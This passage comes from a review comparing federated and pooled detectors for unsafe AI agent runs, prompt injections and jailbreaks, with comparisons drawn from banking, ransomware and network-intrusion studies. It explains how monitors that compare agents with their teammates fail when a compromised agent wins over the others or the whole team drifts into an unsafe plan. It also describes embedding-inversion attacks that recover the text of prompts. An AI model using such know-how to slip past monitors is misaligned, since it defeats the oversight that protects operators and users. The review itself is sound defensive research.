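| Pooled | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.676 |
| Federated, plain averaging | 0.705 | 0.850 | 0.653 |
| FGLGuard | 0.726 | 0.895 | 0.680 |
| *Number of test runs* | *400* | *113* | *47* |

The scores in the table are AUROCs. An operator deciding whether to join a federation would care most about the comparison with local-only training, which FGLGuard beats by 0.06 to 0.13. The researchers split the runs among operators at random, so no operator had systematically seen attacks that the others had not. The gain therefore comes from having more examples of the same kind, and gives little evidence about learning from another company's unusual experience.

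A ready-made detector is a poor substitute for one trained on local data. The detector in the first row follows the method of Wang and colleagues and was trained on synthetic attacks delivered through agents' tools. Its AUROC was 0.999 on new attacks of that type but 0.512, close to chance, on Agent-SafetyBench. Training the same architecture on pooled Agent-SafetyBench runs raised the latter score to 0.695.

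### Does federation beat pooling?

A company that holds all the records can split them randomly into four parts and run FGLGuard on those parts. The best pooled detector must therefore be at least as good as FGLGuard. If a federated detector outperforms a pooled one, the pooled detector's training method could be improved.

The comparison was fair in that the pooled detector uses the same type of attention layer and makes 80 passes over the data, matching FGLGuard's 40 rounds of two passes. But the pooled detector has no counterpart to the proximal term. Plain federated averaging, which also lacks that term, does 0.010 better than pooling on Agent-SafetyBench, 0.040 better on R-Judge and 0.023 worse on AgentDojo. Adding the proximal term improves the results by a further 0.021, 0.045 and 0.027 respectively. It accounts for about two-thirds of FGLGuard's lead over pooling on Agent-SafetyBench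 and all of it on AgentDojo. Someone training on pooled data could also restrain the model, for example by stopping early or averaging several versions.

The pooled detector may differ from FGLGuard in a second way. According to Yu and colleagues, the original detector of Wang and colleagues builds each agent's starting description from incoming messages, so it has no information to build one for an agent that receives none. Yu and colleagues fix this by using the agent's own messages. They call the pooled detector's architecture identical to FGLGuard's, but also describe this fix as their own addition, so it is unclear whether the pooled detector had it. The fix could matter a great deal, because if each possible link between four agents exists with probability 0.2, the agent that gives the final answer receives no messages in about half of the teams.

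Some of the leads are also too small to be conclusive. AgentDojo's test set has 18 unsafe and 29 safe runs, which make 522 unsafe-safe pairs, so FGLGuard's lead of 0.004 there comes from ranking about two more pairs correctly. The lead of 0.031 on Agent-SafetyBench isn't conclusive either, even allowing for both detectors having scored the same runs, because an AUROC of 0.70 on 400 test runs has a standard error of about 0.026. In the paper's other experiments on this benchmark, FGLGuard scores 0.704 and 0.708, while pooled training scores between 0.69 and 0.71.

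The lead of 0.085 on R-Judge is harder to attribute to chance, and the same ordering appears in another test. When Yu and colleagues switched the agents to a different model, Qwen3-8B, all the scores on Agent-SafetyBench fell, but FGLGuard still scored 0.637 and plain averaging 0.621, against 0.580 for the pooled detector. The pooled network probably fits quirks of its small training set, and averaging four networks trained on different runs smooths some of these out. If so, a company with pooled data would benefit from training several networks and averaging them. The results are also encouraging for companies that can't pool their data, since federated training lowered scores little or not at all when the operators had similar records.

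### When the operators' records differ

The results change when the researchers sort the runs by type before distributing them to operators. In the most extreme version, each operator holds runs of only one type, so half of the operators have no unsafe examples. FGLGuard's AUROC falls to 0.578, compared with 0.522 for plain averaging and 0.509 for local-only training. The pooled detector stays near 0.70 because it trains on all the runs, regardless of how they were divided.

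An operator with only safe runs can get its training error close to zero by giving every run a low score. Its model never has to learn what distinguishes safe runs from unsafe ones, and averaging it with other models cannot add that distinction if none of them learned it. The proximal term limits the damage by keeping each operator's model close to the shared one. In a milder test, with eight operators and 80% sorting, FGLGuard scored 0.667 and plain averaging scored 0.646.

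Extreme sorting is plausible in practice, since many businesses that run agents have probably never recorded a serious attack. Real traffic also contains far fewer unsafe runs than these benchmarks, where they make up roughly 40% to 50%. Yu and colleagues reduced the share to 5%, again with 80% sorting. At a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, the detector caught 22% of unsafe runs. In 1,000 runs, that means catching 11 of the 50 unsafe ones and blocking up to 95 harmless ones. They tried to compensate by giving each unsafe example more weight during training, but this cut the catch rate to 0.9%, because a handful of examples then dominated the updates.

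Operators can also differ in the work their agents do. In a separate test, eight operators formed a federation, with two in each of four domains (the three benchmarks and the synthetic tool attacks). This time the pooled detector trained on exactly the same runs as the federated one.

| Test domain | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tool attacks | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.673 | 0.662 |
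| R-Judge | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| AgentDojo | 0.589 | 0.619 |

Here the federated detector roughly matches the pooled one but no longer beats it. Both do better than detectors trained only on other domains, which average between 0.537 and 0.573. Yu and colleagues do not compare joining the federation with training only on an operator's own domain. The AgentDojo result is not promising, because the federation scored 0.589 with 80 AgentDojo runs and 570 from other domains, barely above the 0.584 that single operators achieved in the earlier test with about 48 AgentDojo runs each.

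Giving each domain equal weight helped the smaller ones. Weighting operators by size instead raised the score on Agent-SafetyBench to 0.704 but lowered it to 0.713 on R-Judge and 0.519 on AgentDojo. The published formula doesn't explain this difference. It defines size as the number of agents in the runs, and every domain contributed 1,000 agents, so both methods should give each domain a quarter of the weight. Perhaps the researchers counted runs instead, which would give Agent-SafetyBench 38% of the weight and AgentDojo 12%, and would fit the results.

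Detection also depends on how operators connect their agents. In a one-seed test on Agent-SafetyBench, FGLGuard scored 0.704 for randomly connected teams and between 0.860 and 0.880 for teams with regular layouts (chains, trees or stars). A detector trained on random teams scored at least 0.804 on the regular layouts, but detectors trained on a regular layout scored below 0.60 on random teams. An operator with an unusual layout may therefore gain little from a model that learned mostly from other companies' layouts.

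### Stopping attacks in live runs

Yu and colleagues also let FGLGuard intervene while agents worked on AgentDojo tasks. The attacker's success rate fell 43%, from 0.401 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.46) without a guard to 0.230 (0.18 to 0.28) with it. The intervals do not overlap, which is good evidence that the guard helped against this attack. The attacker used one standard way of planting instructions and did not adapt to the guard.

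The same test gives much weaker evidence that federation beats pooling. The pooled guard's attack success rate was 0.262, which lies within FGLGuard's interval, and the live test used only one random seed. The guards trained by single operators averaged 0.317 but ranged from 0.159 to 0.398. Some of their thresholds blocked almost everything and others almost nothing, so the guard with the lowest attack success rate was not necessarily the most useful.

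To check for such over-blocking, the researchers measured how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking. The completion rate was 0.575 without a guard, 0.650 with FGLGuard and 0.500 with the pooled guard. A guard is unlikely to make agents better at harmless work. All three rates are multiples of 1/40, so the test may have involved as few as 40 tasks, with 23, 26 and 20 completed, in which case the differences could easily be due to chance.

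FGLGuard is also fast, taking about 50 milliseconds per check on an ordinary processor, compared with about 2.2 seconds for a guard that uses a language model as a judge. The language-model judge blocked between 17% and 54% of runs on harmless tasks.

### Why detectors without labels failed

FGLGuard needs labelled examples of unsafe runs. If a detector could work without them, each operator might manage alone, and there would be less reason to federate. Yu and colleagues tested two detectors that train only on normal runs and look for the team member that differs from the rest.

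Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, add random noise to some agents' message codes, and train a network to give normal agents similar descriptions and the altered ones different descriptions. In use, the detector scores agent i by

s(i) = −(1/N) · Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where N is the number of agents, zᵢ is the network's description of agent i, and sim measures how alike two descriptions are. The less an agent resembles its teammates, the higher its score. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, instead measure each agent's distance from the average theme of the conversation, at the level of both whole messages and single words. They state the assumption behind this approach, which is that most agents in a conversation are benign.

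In a team of four, suppose the similarity is 1 between agents that behave alike and 0 otherwise. If one agent is malicious, it scores −0.25 and the three honest agents each score −0.75, so the malicious one stands out. If it wins over two of the others, the remaining honest agent scores −0.25 and looks malicious instead. If all four go along with an unsafe plan, each scores −1, exactly as four honest agents in full agreement would.

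The results broadly fit this account. On a benchmark with planted attackers, the detector of Miao and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.788 and that of Pan and colleagues 0.880. Their scores fell to 0.456 and 0.485 on Agent-SafetyBench, which had no planted attackers and where unsafe behaviour arose in the course of the work. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to agents drifting together, so that none deviates from the group, but they do not measure the drift directly. The detector of Pan and colleagues also scored 0.788 on R-Judge, which does not fit this explanation. However, R-Judge is an awkward test of it, because Yu and colleagues had to convert its records into chains of agents.

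Both detectors compare an agent with its teammates in the same run, so their failures do not rule out every detector that works without labels. A detector that compared the whole run with normal runs from many operators might notice a team that had drifted together. Federated training could help by exposing the detector to a wider range of normal behaviour, but Yu and colleagues did not test such a method.

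### A test that was too easy

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a model's input to make the model do something its user or operator did not intend. *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning* (Jayathilaka, 2025) compared federated and pooled detectors for it, using 509 prompts. Each detector was a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, and took numerical codes of the prompts as input. Jayathilaka divided 407 training prompts among three simulated parties. One party's prompts were about 90% benign and another's about 90% malicious. The paper describes the third party's prompts as balanced in one place and as 90% malicious in another.

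After ten rounds of averaging, the federated detector classified all 102 test prompts correctly, and so did the pooled one. These scores don't show which detector is better or whether the gap between them is small. A detector with a true error rate of 2.9% would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 102 prompts, so one detector could make many times as many errors as the other in practice. The results also don't show whether sharing helped, because Jayathilaka did not test detectors trained by one party alone, which might have scored 100% too.

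Jayathilaka acknowledges that the perfect scores reflect a small, controlled dataset. Such scores can be a poor guide to performance on other tests, as with the detector that scored 0.999 on synthetic tool attacks and 0.512 on Agent-SafetyBench. To show a difference between federated and pooled training, a test has to be hard enough that detectors trained either way make mistakes.

### Other comparisons from 2026

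Iyer (2026) found in *Structural Representations for Cross-Attack Generalization in AI Agent Threat Detection* that sharing between organisations made almost no difference to detection. The experiment divided 2,500 synthetic records of agents at work among five simulated organisations. Each organisation mostly met a different kind of attack, such as prompt injection or attacks that redirect an agent's tools. Local-only training, federated averaging and combining the organisations' separate detectors all gave AUROCs within 0.02 of one another. Iyer did not test a detector trained on the pooled records.

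This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found a large gap between local-only and federated training on sorted data. But each of Iyer's organisations had 250 malicious and 250 benign records, so none had to learn from safe examples alone. Federation may matter less when parties have seen different attacks than when some have seen none.

In Iyer's experiment, the choice of what to record mattered far more. One detector used 26 codes for features such as suspicious phrases and types of tool. The other used nine codes for the sequence of events, such as a user message, a tool call and its result, and ignored what anyone said. Iyer left one type of attack out of training at a time and tested on it. For attacks that redirect tools, the AUROC was 0.39 with the 26 codes and 0.85 with the nine. For social engineering, which works through persuasion, the 26 codes did better, at 0.78 against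 0.67.

These figures probably overstate how well the event sequence works for detection. The sequence records that an agent called a tool, but not which tool or with what instructions, so emailing a file to a colleague and emailing it to a thief produce the same codes. The detector can distinguish attacks from normal activity only if their events follow a different pattern, and Iyer's program for generating records may have introduced that difference. Iyer notes that real attackers could imitate normal sequences.

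The same experiment measured how much differential privacy weakens detection on records from AI agents, which has rarely been done. Differential privacy at ε = 2.35 lowered the average AUROC on unfamiliar attacks from 0.83 to 0.72. That is a substantial loss for a fairly loose guarantee, under which one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than ten.

Some papers have titles that suggest a similar comparison but study something else. *SafeLM* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reports 98% accuracy at detecting harmful content, but its data are records of network intrusions, and it has no pooled detector for comparison. It does show the familiar effect of skewed data. With 50 parties, the accuracy of plain federated averaging fell from 98.2% to 93.8% when the parties' data differed strongly. In *DP-FlogTinyLLM*, a language model is the detector, and it monitors computer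 servers rather than an AI system. The federated version performed close to the pooled one, but training took between 14 and 44 hours on one dataset, compared with 23 minutes for an older federated detector.

### Complete cases and simulated companies

All the experiments on AI systems in this section split data by cases. FGLGuard, for example, relies on one operator seeing every message in a team. If the agents belonged to two companies, step 3 would need descriptions of the other company's agents, and sharing those descriptions could expose the text of the agents' messages. The method would need a redesign to run on a split by facts, let alone to find one actor behind several accounts.

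The federations are also simulated. Yu and colleagues trained all their detectors on a single computer, with every operator using the same record format and taking part in every round. On each benchmark, the operators also shared one standard for what counts as unsafe, whereas real companies would probably use different judges. Yu and colleagues had a second AI model relabel samples of their Agent-SafetyBench runs, and its agreement with the original judge was only about 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each company used its own judge, federated averaging would blend such disagreements into the shared detector, and no company could inspect the others' runs to find their cause.

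## Experiments in other fields: networks, banks and standard datasets

Researchers have compared federated and pooled detectors far more often on network traffic, machine sensors and payments than on AI systems. Most of the non-AI studies split data by cases, as the AI experiments do, but they cover more datasets and more types of detector. Banking trials can also test a split by facts, because a single transfer can leave records at two banks, or by actor, because a money launderer may use accounts at a dozen banks.

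### A benchmark on standard datasets

*FedAD-Bench* (Anwar, Moser and colleagues, 2024) compares pooled and federated training for five detectors on four public datasets. Two datasets contain medical measurements. The other two, KDDCUP10 and NSL-KDD, contain network connections, including attacks. The detectors learn only from normal records. The researchers trained them on half of these records and tested them on the other half plus all the anomalies. For federated training, they split the training records evenly among three parties and used federated averaging.

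They scored each detector on five measures, including AUROC, and counted a win only if one version was better on at least one measure and worse on none. Pooled training won 8 of the 20 comparisons. They credit federated training with four wins, but their table supports only three, because the federated version did worse on one measure in one of the four. The other comparisons were ties or had mixed results.

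Federated training's largest win over pooled training came with the NeuTraLAD detector on NSL-KDD, where AUROC was 0.86 federated and 0.37 pooled. Anwar and colleagues attribute such wins to regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting the quirks of its training data. Each round of averaging pulls the parties' models back towards a common one. A similar effect probably explains part of FGLGuard's lead over pooling. But an AUROC of 0.37 is worse than guessing, so NeuTraLAD's pooled training had failed, and the comparison is weak evidence about federation.

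Two other details weaken the regularisation explanation. On KDDCUP10, the researchers gave two of the federated detectors, including NeuTraLAD, ten times as many passes over the data as the pooled versions, because they had not converged in the planned time. They also tried the proximal term that FGLGuard uses, at three strengths. NeuTraLAD's AUROC on KDDCUP10 went from 0.65 without the term to 0.83, 0.41 and 0.87 as they made it stronger. If the term worked simply by preventing overfitting, the middle setting should not have been so much worse than the other two. The scores may just vary a lot between training runs.

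How much a detector loses from federation depends on its design. An ordinary autoencoder stayed within 0.05 of its pooled version on every measure. DeepSVDD learns to place normal records close together and flags those that land far away. Its AUROC on NSL-KDD fell from 0.98 to 0.89, and to 0.26 with the same records divided among seven parties. *Federated Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection in Industrial Automation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in factory sensor data. Of the three detectors that did best with pooled data, one improved with federated training, and the other two had the largest losses of all the detectors tested.

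### Scores that depend on the test

On the thyroid dataset, where about 2.5% of records are anomalies, one pooled detector had an AUROC of 0.74 but a precision of only 0.22. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true anomalies, so 78% of this detector's alarms were false. Anwar and colleagues therefore warn against relying on AUROC alone. Many studies use F1, which combines precision P and catch rate R:

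F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how common anomalies are in the test. A detector that catches 90% of anomalies and falsely flags 10% of normal cases has a precision and F1 of 0.90 if half of the test cases are anomalies. If 1% are anomalies, the same detector has a precision of 0.08 and an F1 of 0.15. Anomalies make up about 65% of the NSL-KDD test in the benchmark, so a rule that flagged every record would have an F1 of 0.79. F1 scores from such tests aren't a guide to how a detector would perform on AI traffic, where misuse is rare.

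### Merging what the parties have learned

Some detectors have parts that do not average well. A memory autoencoder, for example, stores a list of typical normal records in compressed form and uses them to rebuild each new record. Suppose two parties both learn the typical records (1, 0) and (0, 1), but store them in opposite orders. Averaging the lists row by row gives (0.5, 0.5) twice, which matches neither record. In the original benchmark, the parties did not share these lists, and Anwar and colleagues called for better ways to combine them.

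*Federated Attention Autoencoders with a Stochastic Aggregation Scheme for Anomaly Detection* (Ilić, Savić and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the common list from rows drawn at random from the parties' lists, which keeps each typical record intact, and tests this on KDDCUP10.

| F1 | 3 parties | 50 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Local-only, best party | 0.878 | 0.989 |
| Federated, ordinary autoencoder | 0.953 | 0.962 |
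| Federated, memory lists averaged | 0.976 | 0.850 |
| Federated, memory rows drawn at random | 0.982 | 0.989 |

With 50 parties, averaging the lists did serious damage, but drawing rows at random avoided it. The benefit of joining a federation varied widely between parties. Half of them scored at least 0.974 alone, so they would have done worse with the ordinary federated autoencoder. The weakest scored 0.797 alone and had much more to gain.

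These scores are probably too high, because Ilić and colleagues used the test set to pick each method's best training round. The local-only detectors were also ordinary autoencoders, so the comparison with the last row mixes the effect of sharing with the effect of adding a memory. The study did not include a pooled detector. *Attention, Anomalies! Handling Attention Layers in Unsupervised Federated Outlier Detection* (2026) extended this work by replacing random drawing with guided selection. The new methods did about as well as others on standard datasets and better when the parties' data were strongly skewed.

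### When the parties' records differ

The 2024 benchmark divided its data evenly, so it cannot show the effect of skewed data. Two studies of jet engines give some idea, although they predict how long an engine will last instead of detecting anomalies. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) first divided similar engines at random among four parties. The prediction error was 15.02 with local-only training, 14.16 with federated averaging and 14.02 with pooled training, so federated averaging achieved 86% of the improvement from pooling. On a skewed split of two engine datasets, pooling reduced the error about four times as much, from 17.92 to 13.77, but federated averaging failed. Parties with very different records may therefore benefit most from each other's data but be the hardest to serve with a simple average.

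*Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling* (2026) compared the same three kinds of training, with ten parties and four engine datasets. Federated training beat the average local-only model on all four datasets. It clearly beat pooled training on one and clearly lost to it on two. Federated training helped the weakest parties most. On one dataset, the worst local-only model had an error of 36.5 operating cycles, compared with 17.7 for the federated model.

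Results also vary between medical datasets. In *Med-MMFL* (2026), a benchmark of medical prediction tasks, pooled and federated training usually differed by less than 1.5%, but pooling was nearly 7% more accurate than the best federated method on one collection of chest X-rays.

### A shared detector still needs a threshold

After training a shared detector, the parties still have to decide which scores should raise an alarm. Suppose three businesses use the same autoencoder to watch their agents. At business A, reconstruction errors on ordinary runs go up to 2, but A has never recorded an attack, so it can't tell whether a threshold of 3 or 8 would be better. Business B has recorded an attack with an error of 4. If A and B share this information, they can settle on 3.

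Now suppose business C does more varied work. Its ordinary errors range from 3 to 5, and attacks there score about 8. No single threshold works for all three businesses, because a threshold of 3 would flag nearly everything at C, while 6 would suit C but miss the attack at B.

Laridi and colleagues, whose method for agreeing on a threshold appeared earlier, compared shared thresholds with ones each party sets for itself. When they divided the data evenly, the shared threshold gave an F1 0.002 to 0.021 higher than the best local method on all three datasets. They then gave six parties different kinds of records.

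| How the parties set the threshold | Shuttle sensors | Credit-card fraud | Forest land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, using labelled anomalies | 0.925 | 0.873 | 0.835 |
| Local, using labelled anomalies | 0.912 | 0.871 | 0.856 |
| Best method without labelled anomalies | 0.478 | 0.856 | 0.809 |

Local thresholds performed best on the forest data. Having labelled anomalies mattered more than sharing, especially on the shuttle data, where every method that used them scored above 0.90 and all the others scored below 0.48. The shared method requires each party to test candidate thresholds on its own labelled anomalies, so a business that has never recorded an attack cannot calculate a catch rate.

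Laridi and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a party would do better with a shared or a local threshold, using summary statistics of the party's errors. The model was right 89% of the time on the datasets it had learned from, but only 68% of the time on a new one. A party joining a federation with an unfamiliar kind of data could not rely on such a model to choose between the two thresholds.

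### Unusual for whom?

Skewed data also affect what counts as an anomaly. An event can be unusual for one party (a local outlier) or across all parties (a global outlier). For example, an agent copying 10,000 files at three in the morning is a nightly event at a backup company but might be theft at a law firm. A detector trained on both companies' records may learn that copying files at night is normal and miss a theft that the law firm's own detector would have detected.

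Conversely, if most of a reseller's customers belong to a single distillation campaign, a local-only detector there learns to treat the campaign's requests as normal. A shared detector could still flag them, because customers elsewhere rarely send such requests. A federation therefore needs a way to combine a shared definition of normal behaviour with each party's own.

*FedMon* (Zehra, Syed and Faseeha, 2025) combines the two by having parties share one model and each keep a second one private. It is designed to watch clusters of cloud servers by recording network events and the requests that programs make to the operating system. All clusters train the shared model on normal activity. Each cluster then uses that model's output to train its own detector, which looks for local outliers. The researchers attacked three clusters, one with cryptocurrency mining, one with data theft and one with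 attempts at remote control. They also simulated a cluster that sends poisoned updates.

The federated detector had an F1 of 0.92 and used over 60% less bandwidth than sending all the data to one place. Zehra and colleagues also planned to test isolated and pooled arrangements, but they report no accuracy figures for either in the text, so their results are better evidence about bandwidth than about detection. All three clusters also ran on a single computer.

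*PFAE* (Dinh, Krunz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which parties record different kinds of facts. In its experiments, each of eight parties had a different dataset, ranging from heart measurements to spam and credit-card fraud. Each party trains a private network that converts its records into a common format, and all parties share a second network that processes the result. A record's anomaly score combines the rebuilding errors of both networks.

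With all eight parties, the average AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.732 for ordinary autoencoders that were each trained on one dataset. These are local-only detectors, although Dinh and colleagues call them "centralized". The entire gain comes from NSL-KDD, where the local-only detector scored 0.267 and the federated one 0.746. On the other seven datasets, the local-only average was slightly higher, at 0.798 against 0.788. Nearly half of the records in NSL-KDD are attacks, so an autoencoder trained on all of them without labels can learn to reconstruct attacks well. Reversing the local-only detector's scores would have given 0.733, almost as good as the federated result. The study shows that parties with different records can train a detector together, but gives little reason to think that they benefit.

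### Ransomware and ships

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment to unlock them. In *Federated Cyber Defense*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues (2025) tested federated ransomware detection for Sherpa.ai, which sells a federated learning platform. They used recordings of how ordinary programs and ransomware read and wrote data on four Windows 7 machines with different disks. Unlike most detectors in this section, theirs learned from labelled examples of both kinds of program.

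| Training | Accuracy | Approximate errors in 15,923 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Local-only (four machines) | 0.905–0.930 | 1,110–1,510 |
| Federated | 0.986 | 220 |
| Pooled | 0.999 | 16 |

Federation removed most of the errors that local-only models made, but it still made about 14 times as many errors as pooling the data. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues say this is because their federated method exchanges models only twice, to save time. More rounds might narrow the gap.

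The gain over local-only training is harder to interpret, because the researchers tested every detector on data from all four machines, and each local-only detector had to judge three machines it had never seen. A company that wants to protect only its own machines would need to know how well its local detector works on those, which the paper does not report. The test may also have been too easy, because the researchers chose test cases at random from the same recordings as the training cases, so the detectors did not have to recognise a new type of ransomware.

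*Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Movement Data* (Graser, Weissenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test, using real data with no labels. It took about 45 million position reports, covering a year, from ships near Gothenburg and divided them among three imaginary receiving stations with overlapping ranges. The detector divides the sea into a grid and stores typical positions, speeds and directions for each square. In the federated version, a server gathers these records from the stations and merges the most similar ones. The detector then flags ships that are somewhere new, or moving at an unusual speed or in an unusual direction.

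On 4.5 million new ship reports, the federated detector flagged 91,368 of the 152,699 that the pooled detector flagged, or 60%, plus 31,828 others. The two detectors agreed on 98% of all reports, but only because both classed most reports as normal. Nobody knows which reports were true anomalies, so the disagreements may be mistakes by either detector. Still, two detectors that agree on nearly all reports can lead to investigations of quite different cases. The stations had to send 0.44 GB of model data to the server, compared with 23.4 GB of raw reports for pooling.

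### Banks and money laundering

The UK and US governments ran a prize competition in 2022 and 2023 for ways to detect suspicious payments without pooling banks' data. The competition used synthetic data from Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks. Swift held the payments and the banks held facts about the accounts, so this was a split by facts. The account numbers in the payment messages linked the two sets of data.

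Money laundering can also produce a split by actor. *Project Aurora*, a 2023 study by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, simulated launderers who pass money through layers of accounts at different banks and in different countries. Each payment may look ordinary to the banks involved even though the whole pattern looks unusual. Ilić and colleagues call such a group of related cases a collective anomaly. The project's best detector was a graph neural network, like FGLGuard but with accounts as points and payments as links.

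BIS compared this detector and simpler ones with the fixed rules that banks commonly use. Its figures are approximate, and those for each shared arrangement come from its best detector.

| Arrangement | Launderers caught | False alarms compared with rules at single banks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules at single banks | Up to 25% | – |
| Machine learning at single banks | More than twice as many as the rules | 40% fewer |
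| Data pooled within each country | 60% | Nearly 80% fewer |
| Federated training across all banks | Slightly under 70% | 40% fewer |
| Pooled within countries, federated between them | 70% | Nearly 80% fewer |
| Data pooled across borders | 75% | 80% fewer |

Federated training across all banks caught nearly as many launderers as training on pooled data. But it reduced false alarms no more than machine learning at single banks did, so investigators would still have to check far more innocent customers than with pooled data. The catch rates also count individual launderers and don't measure how much of the network behind them was uncovered. BIS found that federated training improved each bank's detection of its own launderers but could miss the links between them, while the pooled detector revealed more of the structure across countries.

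Federated averaging has this limit because it trains on each party's own cases and never on links between parties. The arrangement that pools data within countries and trains a federated model between them has the same limit at national borders, so it can reveal a network inside one country but cannot trace it into another.

Banks can pool data without handing over readable records. BIS first tried to encrypt all the data in a form that allows calculations without decryption, but the encrypted data was too large to process, even on computers with up to 70 GB of memory. It then encrypted only identifying details, such as account numbers, and added random noise to the payment data. With this protection, the detector using data pooled across borders caught about 75% of launderers, compared with about 80% without it. The project did not test private set intersection, which lets parties find entries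 their lists have in common.

All these results come from synthetic data that suited the detectors. Every bank recorded the same facts in the same format, with nothing missing, and no laundering scheme lasted more than 14 days. The project also assumed that launderers' habits stay the same over time. Real launderers could respond to better detection by waiting longer between payments.

Swift (2025) later tested federated fraud detection with 13 banks and ten million artificial transactions. It announced that the shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The announcement does not define "effective", so the catch rate could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. It also gives no false-alarm rate and no comparison with a model trained on the banks' pooled data. Swift planned a second round of tests with real transactions.

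### From payments to AI usage

Developers of AI models would struggle to get labels as good as those in the banking trials. In Project Aurora, every launderer was labeled correctly because the researchers had created the data. Real banks also learn of many frauds when customers complain about missing money. Victims of AI misuse often can't tell which model was involved, so its developer may never find out that the requests were malicious. The threshold tests of Laridi and colleagues suggest that worse labels could hurt detection more than keeping the data apart.

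Another difference is that banks exchange payments in standard messages, whereas resellers, developers and agent businesses record different facts about a request. Ordinary federated averaging requires every party to feed the same kinds of facts into the same network. Private networks like those of Dinh and colleagues could translate between formats, but each party would have to retrain its own network whenever it changed what it records. The detectors in Project Aurora also relied on stable patterns, which AI usage often lacks.

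The banks' greatest advantage over AI developers is a shared identifier. A transfer record lists both the sending and receiving accounts, so a detector with pooled records can follow money from bank to bank. An intruder's accounts at two AI developers have no such link. Even if AI companies pooled all their logs, they would have to work out which accounts belong together before a detector could find networks as it did in Project Aurora.

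## Experiments on sharing fingerprints and matches

An intruder with accounts at several AI companies may reuse items such as a prompt that worked, a payment card or a network address. If the companies could compare these items without showing each other their records, a match would provide some of the links between accounts that bank transfers create and AI usage lacks. Cards and addresses can match exactly, but people reword prompts, so prompts need a looser comparison.

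### BinaryShield step by step

*BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes a method, developed at Microsoft, for comparing prompts. A large company may run an office assistant, a consumer chatbot and a coding agent under separate privacy rules, so a service under attack cannot show the offending prompt to the others. With BinaryShield, it can send them a fingerprint of the prompt instead. The method targets prompt injections, a term that Gill and colleagues also use for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules.

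The process starts when a service's own detector flags a prompt.

1. Software replaces personal details with placeholders, so "Email Jane Roe on 555-0100" becomes "Email [PERSON] on [PHONE]".
2. A language encoder turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. In the main tests, the list has 768 numbers.
3. BinaryShield keeps only the sign of each number, writing 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise.
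4. It flips some of the resulting bits at random.
5. The service broadcasts the fingerprint. The other services compare it with fingerprints of prompts in their own logs by counting the bits that differ, and report back only how many prompts matched.

Step 4 uses randomised response, a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects. If respondents sometimes give a false answer on the throw of a die, nobody can hold them to any one answer, but the researcher can still estimate the overall share. BinaryShield keeps each bit with probability

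e^α / (e^α + 1)

and flips it otherwise. A smaller α means more noise. At α = 2, the probability of keeping a bit is 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, so about 12% of the 768 bits flip, which is roughly 92. If an embedding begins (0.31, −0.12, 0.05, −0.44), its code begins 1010, and a flip of the third bit makes that 1000.

Because both services add noise, two fingerprints of the same prompt differ in about 161 bits at α = 2, compared with about 384 for two random codes. The services therefore need a threshold between these values, and 276 worked best for attacks with ten words changed. A service could reduce the expected difference for identical prompts to 92 bits by adding no noise to the codes of its own logged prompts, which never leave its systems.

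### Why raw embeddings are unsafe to share

Embeddings without rounding or noise would give better matches, but an attacker may be able to recover the prompt from them, which is called embedding inversion. The method in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) guesses the text, embeds the guess, and uses the difference between that embedding and the target to correct the guess, repeating until the two embeddings are close. The attacker only needs to be able to run texts through the encoder, which anyone can pay to do with commercial encoders.

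Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and recovered 94% of 32-token passages (about two dozen words) exactly. With a different encoder and passages of about 81 tokens, they recovered only 8%. Many jailbreak prompts are long, which would make them harder to recover word for word.

Users need the most protection when a detector flags a harmless prompt by mistake, and such a prompt may be short. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried to reconstruct questions and instructions of 60 to 80 characters from their embeddings. With one of OpenAI's newer encoders, they recovered 47.4% of the health-related prompts and 24.5% of the general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization. They allowed only five rounds of correction, so an attacker who used more might do better.

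Choosing an unusual encoder may not protect much against inversion attacks. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents an attack that does not need a new inversion model for each encoder. On emails from the energy company Enron, it leaked sensitive information at a rate above 80% for every encoder tested.

### Results on reworded attacks

Gill and colleagues tested BinaryShield on pairs of prompts. Half were pairs that should match, each made up of a real attack and a variant of it written by GPT-4o. The rest were pairs of unrelated harmless prompts, which should not match. For comparison, they also tested SimHash, an older method that gives similar codes to texts with similar wording.

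When GPT-4o replaced up to ten words, both methods were nearly perfect. With 20 words replaced, BinaryShield had an F1 of 0.99 and SimHash 0.96. The difference was large only when GPT-4o paraphrased the whole attack, with BinaryShield scoring 0.94 and SimHash 0.77. These results are for α = 2, so BinaryShield did better despite the added noise.

BinaryShield's F1 score of 0.94 is less impressive for searching a log. Its precision of 0.92 and recall of 0.95 imply that it wrongly matched about 8% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, a service comparing one fingerprint with a million harmless prompts would get about 80,000 false matches. With a stricter threshold, the service would get fewer false matches but miss more paraphrases. The test also left out harder comparisons, such as between an attack and a harmless question about it.

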